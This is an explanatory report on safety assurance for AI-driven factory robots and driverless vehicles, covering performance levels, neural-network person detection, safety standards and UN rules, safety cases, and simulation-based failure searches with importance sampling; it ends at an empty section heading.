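# Safety assurance for AI in factories and on roads: simulation, field testing, monitoring and shutdown

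## Machines that act near people, and why learned software is hard to certify

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that the risk of a machine hurting someone is low enough for people to work beside it or share a road with it. For decades, engineers did this for machines that repeated programmed motions under hand-written software. Robots in factories and warehouses, and vehicles on public roads, now increasingly depend on software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers have a mature method for certifying an emergency stop or a light barrier, but nothing as mature for certifying a neural network that must recognise a person.

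### The machines and the people near them

ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that can move along three or more axes. The earliest, the Unimate, went on show in Chicago in 1961 and could swing parts of up to 500 pounds at high speed. Factories put fences around such arms, so the people at risk are those who go inside to load parts, program the arm or clear a jam. Opening the gate stops the arm, and anyone nearby can press an emergency stop.

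A collaborative application removes the fence between a worker and a robot arm so that the worker can, for example, hand it parts all day. The worker can still reach a stop button, but an arm moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres in the quarter of a second a person needs to react, so the machine has to provide the protection. Mobile robots, which carry goods around a site, endanger anyone who walks the aisles, including visiting lorry drivers with no training. To stop one, a person must catch up with it or call the control room.

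Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds, according to a report in Mint from a Chicago trade fair. Their makers told the paper that they knew of no serious injury, though one humanoid had kicked a small child during a performance in China. An emergency stop may not protect people, because a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on the person who pressed the button.

In a car with driver assistance, the software steers and brakes while a driver watches the road and remains responsible. Occupants and everyone else on the road bear the risk, and the driver can intervene if still paying attention. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. In a driverless vehicle, nobody on board is ready to take over. According to a British paper summarised by the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), remote staff may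 observe the vehicle, send it information while it drives, drive it themselves, or disable its automated driving until someone lifts the command. None of them can be relied on to brake for a child who steps off the kerb. China and the United States together had 8,000 private robotaxis in 2025, more than double the earlier number, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

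A pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi has not agreed to be near it and lacks the advantages of a technician inside a robot's fence, who knows the robot and carries the key to the gate.

### How engineers certify a conventional safeguard

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a moving arm or a two-tonne car. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood, so putting a fence around the arm greatly reduces the risk even though the hazard is the same. A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when someone reaches in. Deciding which part the arm picks up next usually isn't a safety function.

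ISO 13849-1, the basic standard for the safety-related controls of machines, sets out how to design a safety function. The designer first writes down exactly what the function must do. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what to specify, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour when power is lost, and the conditions for a restart. For a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening of a robot cell, the specification might require the arm to stop within 300 milliseconds when anything blocks a beam, and to stay stopped until someone outside the cell presses reset.

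The designer then decides how reliable the function must be. The answer is a performance level (PL), a grade from a to e tied to the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, which engineers abbreviate as PFH. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anybody. PL a allows up to one in 10,000 hours. PL d, a common requirement for robots, means roughly one dangerous failure per 1 to 10 million hours:

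10⁻⁷ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁶ per hour

PL e is ten times stricter again. The standard does not specify which level a particular application needs (ISO, 2023, scope). A standard for that type of machine may specify it. Otherwise, the designer derives it from how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way.

The designer then shows that random faults are rare enough mostly by adding up the failure rates of the parts in the chain. Suppose the light curtain contributes 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the switches that cut the motor power 1 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 2.9 million hours, which falls within PL d. A robot that runs 6,000 hours a year would lose its protection about once in 480 years, and a company with 500 such robots would see this happen about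 once a year. The failure could injure someone only if they reached in before anyone noticed the fault.

Good parts alone rarely achieve such rates. Designers duplicate channels so that the function still works if one fails, and they add self-tests. According to DGUV, the self-test in one common single-channel design must either run at least 100 times as often as the function is needed, or run when the function is needed and still prevent the harm.

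Calculations do not cover design faults, such as a wrong line of code that is present in every copy from the first day. Engineers call these systematic failures and guard against them through set procedures. They plan who does what and follow the V model, in which each step from specification down to code has a matching review or test on the way back up. The evidence consists of records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that confirms it.

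### What goes wrong with a network that detects people

Suppose the company that builds the cell wants the arm to stop for people but keep working when a pallet goes by. A plain light curtain cannot tell a person from a pallet, so the company adds a camera and a neural network trained on labelled pictures of people. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

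The machine's reaction is as easy to specify for a camera with a neural network as for a light curtain, but the trigger is much harder. A light curtain triggers when a beam is blocked, which a technician can test with a rod of known thickness. The network has to trigger on a person, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a person. The worker may be kneeling with their back to the camera, or their chest may be hidden behind a box they are carrying. The network instead learns from training pictures, which are only a sample of how people can appear. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the code carries out the network's arithmetic correctly without learning whether the network will detect the kneeling worker.

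The network can miss that worker even when the camera, memory and processor all work as designed, and the same picture would produce the same miss tomorrow. Self-tests would not catch this, because they detect components that have departed from their design. Running two copies of the network helps little, since copies fed much the same view will tend to miss the worker together. A second network, trained separately, may also miss the worker if both developers collected their training pictures in similar places.

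If people enter the robot's space ten times an hour and the network misses one entry in 10,000, there will be one unprotected entry per 1,000 hours, a thousand times the most that PL d allows. These numbers are invented, but generous to the network. To match PL d, it would have to miss fewer than one entry in 10 million. However, the hourly rate in ISO 13849-1 counts hardware faults, not misjudgements, so a processor can meet the PL d rate while the network running on it misses a person about every six weeks of continuous operation.

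Even the figure of one in 10,000 would hold only where conditions resemble the test pictures. If the developer photographed car plants in summer, the figure is weak evidence of how the software will perform in a cold store where everyone wears a hooded coat. Conditions also change after release, for example when the factory buys new workwear, an electrician changes the lamps, or oil settles on the lens. Hardware ages too, but manufacturers publish how many cycles a switch survives, so the designer can schedule its replacement, whereas no data sheet gives the number of months for which a set of training pictures stays representative.

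On roads, the same difficulty can extend to the entire driving task, because some developers now build end-to-end systems, in which a single model handles everything from perception to decision. A Japanese paper of October 2026 to the UN working group on automated driving, again as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises concerns that there is limited insight into how such a system decides, and that it is difficult to reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause after an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues before considering amendments to the rules.

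A learned controller is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. In most designs, a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input every time, but engineers have no way to know that output in advance for inputs nobody has tried. Mint's description of older robots as "deterministic" and AI-driven humanoids as "probabilistic" is common but therefore slightly misleading.

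Older technology shares some of these problems. Large conventional programs also contain design faults that no review caught, and a radar can lose a stationary car against a steel bridge without any component failing. But the limits of a person detector cannot be described on one page, as those of a light curtain can. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 does not solve this problem because, as DGUV notes, its section on software contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

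One solution is to keep the network out of the safety function. If a fence and a conventional gate switch keep people away, their safety doesn't depend on how well a learned controller handles parts. Agility, an Oregon company whose humanoids work at an auto-parts factory, runs them inside a Plexiglas cage. But a caged robot cannot work among people, and that is much of the reason for wanting a humanoid. A driverless car cannot be fenced off from pedestrians, so it has to recognise them.

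### Factory floor and open road

A factory owner controls the lighting, the floor markings, who may enter and what training they get, while the operator of a driverless vehicle controls only where and when it drives. The conditions in which a machine is designed to work are called its operational design domain (ODD). For a robotaxi, the ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, below 70 kilometres per hour and without snow. For a warehouse robot, it might be certain aisles and certain loads. An ODD narrows what the machine will meet, but on a road the operator cannot control who else is there, and the ODD of most city services covers encounters with, for example, a drunk cyclist without lights.

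Factories and roads differ even more in how safe it is for a machine to stop. A fixed arm that stops is usually safe within a fraction of a second, so its designers can make it stop whenever there is doubt, although false alarms reduce production. On a motorway, a false alarm can injure people because the cars behind may not brake in time, and a vehicle that stops on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance creates a different danger. Braking whenever it is unsure is therefore not enough to make a driverless car safe. After a fault, the car must also keep steering and braking until it reaches a tolerably safe place to stop, which requires working backup equipment, whereas a factory arm often needs only a reliable way to cut the power.

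### The main standards and rules

Standards are voluntary, but they may have legal effect. In the European Union, a machine that meets a recognised ("harmonised") standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The last three rows of the table list government rules.

| Standard or rule | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots (Part 1) and their installation (Part 2) | Both parts published in 2025 |
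| ISO 13849 | Safety-related controls of machines | Part 1 published in 2023; Part 2 under revision |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in the electronics of road vehicles | Second edition published in 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle hazards that arise without a fault | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step short of a full standard |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products, chiefly vehicles | Third edition published in 2023 |
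| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of vehicles with an ADS | Voted in June 2026; not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same requirements for countries outside the approval system | Voted in June 2026; takes effect through national rules |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, took nearly eight years to revise. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), it now includes the requirements for collaborative applications, which were previously in a separate document. The standard only partly covers humanoids. A reader commenting on that article points out that the new definition includes an arm on a mobile platform but leaves the hazards of moving about to other standards.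 Mint reports that an ISO panel is working on a standard for robots that can lose their balance and expects to publish it by mid-2028.

The two UN texts have different legal force. Countries in the 1958 agreement, which covers Regulation No. 185, accept one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada and China belong, has no mutual recognition, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must put the text through its own rule-making. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force roughly a month away, but that cannot be right for Regulation No. 185, because the United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, still lists it as a draft and gives the parties six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. According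 to a session report reproduced with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the regulation's drafters relied less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* took machines out of the part of the AI Act that would have applied its full high-risk requirements to them directly. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the move concerning, because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement once did. The amendment does oblige the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI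 Act, so whether the concern is justified will depend on the new requirements, which have not yet been published. Until then, the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full, but EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standard under it yet deals with AI, so the builder with the camera and the network will have to make the safety case without one.

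## Setting the safety target and building the safety case

The builder of a robot cell and the developer of a robotaxi follow the same steps. They state the operational design domain (ODD), list what could hurt someone inside it, rate each hazard, decide how much risk is acceptable, and attach evidence to each claim that the risk stays below that limit. They have to set the limit before they see the test results, because a team that sets it afterwards will tend to choose one that its system already meets.

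### From tasks to a performance level

Robot safety engineers assess risk task by task because loading parts and clearing a jam expose people to the same arm in different ways. Suppose an arm takes metal castings from a worker at an opening in the fence. Its operational design domain (ODD) is short: one arm, castings up to 10 kilograms, indoor lighting and trained staff. To list the hazards, the assessor first reads the work instructions. These seldom mention actions such as leaning in to grab a dropped part, so the assessor also watches a shift and asks people what they do when something goes wrong.

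ISO 13849-1 includes a chart for turning each hazard into a required performance level (PL). Could the injury be serious, meaning death or lasting damage (S = 1), or only slight (S = 0)? Are people exposed often, say more than once every 15 minutes (F = 1), or seldom (F = 0)? Would they have little chance of getting out of the way (P = 1) or a real one (P = 0)? The chart's eight outcomes amount to a simple sum:

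steps above PL a = 2S + F + P

For this invented cell, the assessor might arrive at the following ratings.

| Task | What could happen | S | F | P | Required PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a casting every two minutes | The arm hits the worker's head at full speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | e |
| Clearing a jam once a shift | The arm restarts and crushes the technician | 1 | 0 | 1 | d |
| Grabbing a dropped part once a week | The arm hits the worker from behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | d |
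| Teaching the arm a new position at 250 mm per second | The arm pins a hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | c |

PL e is expensive, so the designer first tries to change the machine. If the arm moves slowly enough near the opening for the loader to step back, P drops to 0 and the requirement for loading falls to PL d. Limiting the speed then becomes a safety function too, with its own required level. A light curtain that stops the arm at PL d can meet the requirement for loading. A neural network that monitors the approach could slow the arm earlier and avoid some abrupt stops, but the assessor would not count it as protection.

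The calculation is less exact than it looks, because two competent assessors may disagree about whether a loader could dodge the arm. That one answer moves the requirement between d and e, a tenfold difference in the permitted failure rate. A good assessment therefore records the reason for each answer so that others can dispute it.

### Hazards of driving, with and without a fault

A robotaxi's ODD is much longer. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules required the manufacturer to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A hypothetical robotaxi might drive by day and night on city streets with speed limits up to 50 kilometres per hour, past parked vans and playing children.

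Besides collisions, a hazard list by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) includes hard braking that hurts passengers, doors that trap them, fire, electric shock, and a medical emergency or an assault on board. For hazards outside the vehicle, the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), pair each type of road user with what it might do, and include animals, debris and shopping carts. Such lists are still debated. A session report reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records a proposal to count animals as road users in the UN rules, which led some experts to ask whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

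Engineers use ISO 26262 to rate a possible failure by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in situations where the failure matters, and whether anyone could still control the outcome. The ratings give a grade from A to D, with D being the strictest, which sets how rigorously they must develop the part. Sudden loss of braking in city traffic would normally get a D. If nobody on board can take over, control depends largely on whether other people can get out of the way.

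ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The 2024 guidance to the EU rules from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) distinguishes two sources of such hazards. Either the developers specified the wrong behaviour, such as letting the car pass a parked van at full speed, or they specified the right behaviour but the system cannot deliver it, for example because low sun blinds a camera.

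ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can make the system handle known hazardous scenarios safely or exclude them from the operational design domain (ODD). They must search for unknown hazardous scenarios, but no search can prove that it found them all, so the safety case needs an argument that any that remain are rare.

### How safe a driverless vehicle should be

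The whole car needs its own limit on how many people it may injure, because a grade of D for the brakes doesn't set one. The target with the widest appeal is that a driverless car should be safer than the average driver, but that average includes people who are drunk, tired or reading their phones. Suppose a city's drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, while its sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers have 2.5. A driverless car with three would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers most of us would choose to ride with.

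The UN rules instead require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The British government plans to adopt the same standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, says this standard is higher than that of the average driver and argues that a stricter one would delay deployment and its benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the idea and 39% opposed it. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission asked about this standard and two others, one of which was to be safer than the average driver. Some respondents said all three were too low.

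Nobody has defined such a driver precisely. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who carried out public research for the department, note that earlier consultation left the standard without a clear definition. People in the workshops described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash rates. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

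A maximum rate avoids the vagueness. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. A thousand robotaxis that each drive 5,000 hours a year would total five million hours a year, so the limit would be one death every two years on average. The boundary between PL d and PL e is also 10⁻⁷ per hour, but a PL limits failures of a safeguard, not deaths.

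The Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target. Showing that vehicles meet one would take far more driving than small British trials can provide, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash figures also arrive after the government must decide whether to authorise the vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a numerical target the only test, but a developer still needs one internally to decide whether a rare hazard deserves another month of work.

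Another possible target concerns who bears the risk. Under the draft British principles, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This condition supplements the other targets rather than replacing them, because a car could spread its risk evenly and still be dangerous to everybody.

"Absence of unreasonable risk", which appears in most of the rules, can mean any of these. Under the EU's 2022 definition, the overall risk to occupants and others must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, which is close to the average-driver test. The UN rules use the same phrase alongside the competent and careful driver standard. Readers of a safety case therefore need to know which definition it uses before they can judge its evidence.

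### What the UN rules demand

Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, meaning standing arrangements for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking that they are resolved. Independent auditors examine the system periodically. An auditor might pick a hazard the company marked as resolved last year and ask who signed it off, on what evidence, and whether that person could have refused to do so.

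The manufacturer must also show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, submit a safety case, and report on how the vehicles perform after release. The requirements for driving itself are broad. Sidley quotes one from the draft, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", with no accompanying speed, distance or crash rate.

One reason for having so few pass/fail tests is that the same text has to cover everything from motorway driving to complex city streets, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes. Another, according to the JRC, is that in some critical scenarios nobody can describe the right response simply enough to mark it pass or fail. Fixed thresholds can also be weak. When a hidden pedestrian steps out, the European Commission's 2022 rules require the car to cut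 its speed by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact, so a car travelling at 50 can comply and still hit the person at 30.

The drawback is that much depends on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a lenient authority's approval also counts in the other countries. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competence of approval authorities also covers those that only receive an approval. Britain answered that it binds only the authority that grants one, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

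Countries bring the texts into national law in different ways. The EU treats UN regulations either as requirements for approving a vehicle or as alternatives to its own rules, according to EUR-Lex. In Britain, approval under Regulation No. 185 will come first, and the government will then decide separately whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. China told the UN working group that its national rules would build on the global text with more detailed provisions.

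The global regulation is harder to fit into the United States system, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, explains that a country that decides it cannot adopt a global regulation notifies the UN forum in writing and gives the reason. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text, though the text may still influence regulators and manufacturers there.

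A separate guidance document will advise on how to show that an ADS meets the competent and careful level. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposed wording, under which manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, including national differences, and may use one or both of two approaches. In a reference-driver approach, engineers test a model of a human driver, with a set reaction time and braking strength, in the same scenario as the ADS. If the model avoids the crash, the ADS should too. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, already contains two such models. In a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer lists what a careful driver does, such as slowing near a school, and shows that the ADS does it.

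The proposed wording does not favor either approach. This leaves room for new methods, but it also lets a manufacturer choose whichever approach makes its system look better. The guidance adds no obligations, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. Regulation No. 185 could take effect in January, so the first applicants may have only a draft of the guidance to work from.

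### A person behind a parked van

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. The fragment below covers one hazard for the invented robotaxi, with invented test figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the ODD, the car poses an acceptably low risk to people who step out from behind parked vehicles |
| Argument | The car slows to 25 km/h beside any vehicle that could hide a person, and from that speed it can stop within 6 metres |
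| Evidence | Logs of 50,000 passes of parked vans, 99.5% of them at or below 25 km/h; 300 track runs with a moving dummy; simulations that vary the van's position and the person's speed |
| Counter-evidence | 250 passes above 25 km/h; 12 track runs in which braking began 0.3 seconds after the dummy came into view, all at dusk with the dummy in dark clothing |

The argument depends on the stopping distance d:

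d ≈ v(t₁ + t₂/2) + v²/2a

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t₁ the delay before braking starts, t₂ the time the brakes take to reach full force, and a the deceleration. The European Commission's formula for people and vehicles that cut in front of a car uses t₁ = 0.1 seconds, t₂ = 0.3 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car needs 7.9 metres to stop, so it hits a person who appears 6 metres ahead at 17 kilometres per hour. At 25 kilometres per hour, it needs 5.8 metres and stops in time.

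The dusk runs undermine this. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car needs 7.1 metres to stop from 25 kilometres per hour and hits the person at about 13 kilometres per hour. The developer should change the design or the claim rather than dismiss 12 runs out of 300 as outliers. Lowering the speed beside parked vans to 20 kilometres per hour shortens the stopping distance to 5.1 metres, even with the late braking. The developer must then repeat the tests at the new speed and find out why the car failed to keep to its limit 250 times.

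Some risk remains, because the vehicle will still hit a person who appears 3 metres ahead, at up to 18 kilometres per hour. Suppose the developer limits this hazard to a tenth of the European figure, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. If someone steps out that close once in 200,000 hours and one such impact in a thousand is fatal, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is within the limit. On a street beside a care home, where an impact might be ten times as likely to kill, the rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the safety claim would fail.

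The JRC accepts multiplying the miss rates of separate sensors only where the design of the system shows that their weaknesses are sufficiently independent. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person only one time in a million. But a van can hide a person from both sensors at once, so the actual rate may be higher.

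The two approaches in the UN guidance can also lead to different conclusions about this crash. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car covers 6 metres in 0.72 seconds, so a human who needs a full second to react would not have started braking by then. A reference-driver model that starts at that speed would therefore class the crash as unavoidable. Under a behaviour-based approach, a reviewer could ask whether a careful driver would have passed the van at that speed.

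UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must either address or justify omitting. It also lists common mistakes, which it calls pitfalls, but it sets no pass mark. An assessor using it would ask whether the dummy represents a small child, a wheelchair user or someone on a scooter, who may come out much faster than a walker. They would also ask which measurement in daily service could prove the claim wrong. A count of passes above 20 kilometres per hour would work, provided that someone is required to act when it rises.

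Under ISO/PAS 8800, an assessor would ask what the network must detect, at what distance, and with how much of the body hidden. They would also ask whether the training data contain enough half-hidden people at dusk, and whether the labellers marked them. If pictures from the same street appear in both the training set and the test set, the test result is weak evidence of how the network will perform on other streets. The assessor would also ask which of the 300 track runs the developer will repeat after retraining the network.

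### The dispute over average safety

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the principal author of UL 4600's first draft, has long objected to treating a good average as proof of safety. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that risk can fall on the wrong people even when the overall crash rate is low. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would injure 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries would fall by 30%, but injuries to pedestrians, who get no ride in return for the risk, would rise by 25%.

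His other objection concerns negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use 20 years without a crash as a defence. Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care, so that each reckless act counts however good the fleet's average safety record is. The argument is stronger for software than for people, because every car in the fleet may repeat the same mistake.

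Developers reply that holding back a system that is safer overall also leads to deaths, and that they do consider more than average safety. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has published release criteria that cover traffic rules and the handling of individual conflicts as well as predicted crash rates. It also compares its software with an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted. Waymo claims 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists, and the Department for Transport has repeated these figures. They are evidence against the worry that risk is shifted onto particular groups, at least for those two groups and that one company. Industry respondents told the department that a standard above that of a careful and competent driver would be neither realistic nor measurable.

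Breaking the figures down by group is a fair answer to the first objection, although small groups such as wheelchair users may have too few crashes for a comparison. It does not answer the second, because no statistic shows whether running a particular red light was excusable. A safety case therefore needs a separate claim about conduct, with its own evidence. The draft British principles require compliance with traffic law in addition to an overall improvement in safety, and the UN's ban on causing collisions does not mention averages. The EU's 2022 definition is more open to Koopman's criticism because it refers to an "overall level of risk".

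### How safety cases fail

The best-documented failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case was recent, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports.

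In a 2011 paper on safety cases, the engineer Nancy Leveson attributed the underlying problem to confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and give less weight to contrary evidence. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety, which matters more now that the UN rules rely on them.

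Teams developing driverless cars can make the same mistake, concluding after millions of uneventful miles that their car is safe anyway. Separate columns for counter-evidence, as in the van example, help only if someone has a reason to fill them. That person needs access to the raw test results, enough time to read them, and a manager whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment but lets the assessor work for the same company. An approval authority can check how well this worked by asking for the assessor's objections and the developer's answer to each. If the assessor raised no objections to a machine this complicated, the authority should have someone else examine it.

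## Searching for failures in simulation

The developer of the robotaxi in the parked-van example can send a dummy out in front of the car a few hundred times on a test track. A simulator allows millions of attempts, with changes to the van, the child or the evening light each time. Developers use some simulations to find new ways the car can fail and others to estimate how often it will fail in service, and a method that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

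### What goes in and what comes out

Each run starts from a scenario, for example 30 seconds on a wet street at dusk with a van at the kerb and a child behind it. A model of the world calculates what the cameras would record, how the tyres grip and what other people do next. The software under test receives the simulated sensor data and returns steering and braking commands, which change the sensor data a fraction of a second later. The loop repeats until the scenario ends.

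Engineers then score the run for harm. They may use whether the car hit anyone, its speed at impact, or the risk of serious injury at that speed. If there was no contact, they often use the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 10 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

Waymo takes its virtual scenarios from drives on public roads and closed courses, or builds them from scratch, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Engineers then vary the details, but they cannot try every combination. Ten details with ten possible values each give ten billion scenarios, which would take 317 years to run at one per second.

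The simplest way to run a scenario is to replay a recorded drive, with all other road users moving as they did in the recording. Replay is good for checking whether a new version of the software still detects a pedestrian the old version detected. But if the new version brakes earlier than the old one, a cyclist recorded behind the car may ride into it, although a real cyclist would have braked. In a reactive simulation, other road users respond to the car, so the cyclist can brake. The result then depends on whether simulated cyclists brake like real ones.

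Engineers also choose how much of the real machine to include in a test. Software-only tests can run on thousands of ordinary servers at once, often faster than real time. Hardware-in-the-loop tests must run in real time and need expensive equipment, but they feed simulated signals to the car's actual computer, and sometimes to its brakes, so they can reveal faults such as a processor that slows down when hot. In the van example, a delay of 0.3 seconds between the dummy appearing and the car braking turned a stop into a collision, so a software-only test that assumes an instant response could miss the problem.

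### Why random sampling takes too long

The obvious way to estimate a crash rate is to draw scenarios at random, as often as they occur in real traffic, and count the crashes. Let P be the probability that a run ends in a crash and N the number of runs. On average there will be NP crashes, and a count of rare events typically varies by about its square root. The relative error e is therefore about 1/√(NP), which gives:

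N ≈ 1/(P e²)

If the probability of a crash in each run, P, is one in a million and the developer accepts an error of 10%, the number of runs needed, N, is 100 million. About 100 of those runs will end in a crash, and there is still roughly a one in three chance that the estimate of P is off by more than 10%. At 30 seconds each, the runs amount to 95 years of driving, which would take a thousand processors 35 days at real-time speed. The developer would have to repeat all the runs after changing the software.

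Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who develop tests for automated vehicles, called this problem the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 paper. It also leaves software with few failures to learn from.

### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. If p(x) is how often scenario x occurs in real traffic and q(x) how often the engineer simulates it, the estimate is:

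P ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the run's weight. If the engineer simulates a scenario a thousand times as often as it occurs in reality, each crash in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a car passes a parked van and there are only three possibilities. An engineer runs 10,000 simulations, with someone stepping out by day in half of them and at dusk in the other half.

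| | Nobody steps out | Someone steps out by day | Someone steps out at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in real traffic, p(x) | 0.9989 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that the car hits them | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Share of simulated runs, q(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, p(x)/q(x) | Not needed | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Expected crashes in 10,000 runs | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Crashes × weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weighted crashes add up to 0.2, and dividing by 10,000 gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one crash in 50,000 passes. The error is about 7%, which random sampling would need about nine million runs to match. Leaving out the passes in which nobody steps out does not bias the estimate, because they cannot end in this kind of crash.

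Suppose the engineer is convinced that dusk is the main danger and gives it 99.9% of the runs. That leaves only about ten daytime runs, and nine times out of ten none of them ends in a crash. The estimate is then about 1 × 10⁻⁵, half the true rate. It also looks precise, because it rests on about a thousand dusk crashes that all have the same small weight. One time in ten, a daytime crash occurs, with a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true rate. If the engineer leaves out daytime altogether, no number of runs will correct the result.

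A few runs with very large weights are therefore a warning sign, but in this example such runs usually don't appear. Repeating the estimate with a different q is a better check. Neither check would reveal an error in p(x). If people step out twice as often as the engineer assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

Engineers often choose q by testing a stand-in for the car, such as a simple driving model, and seeing where it fails, but the real car may fail in different situations. To reduce this problem, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-ins and adjusts the mixture as test results come in.

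### Adaptive stress testing

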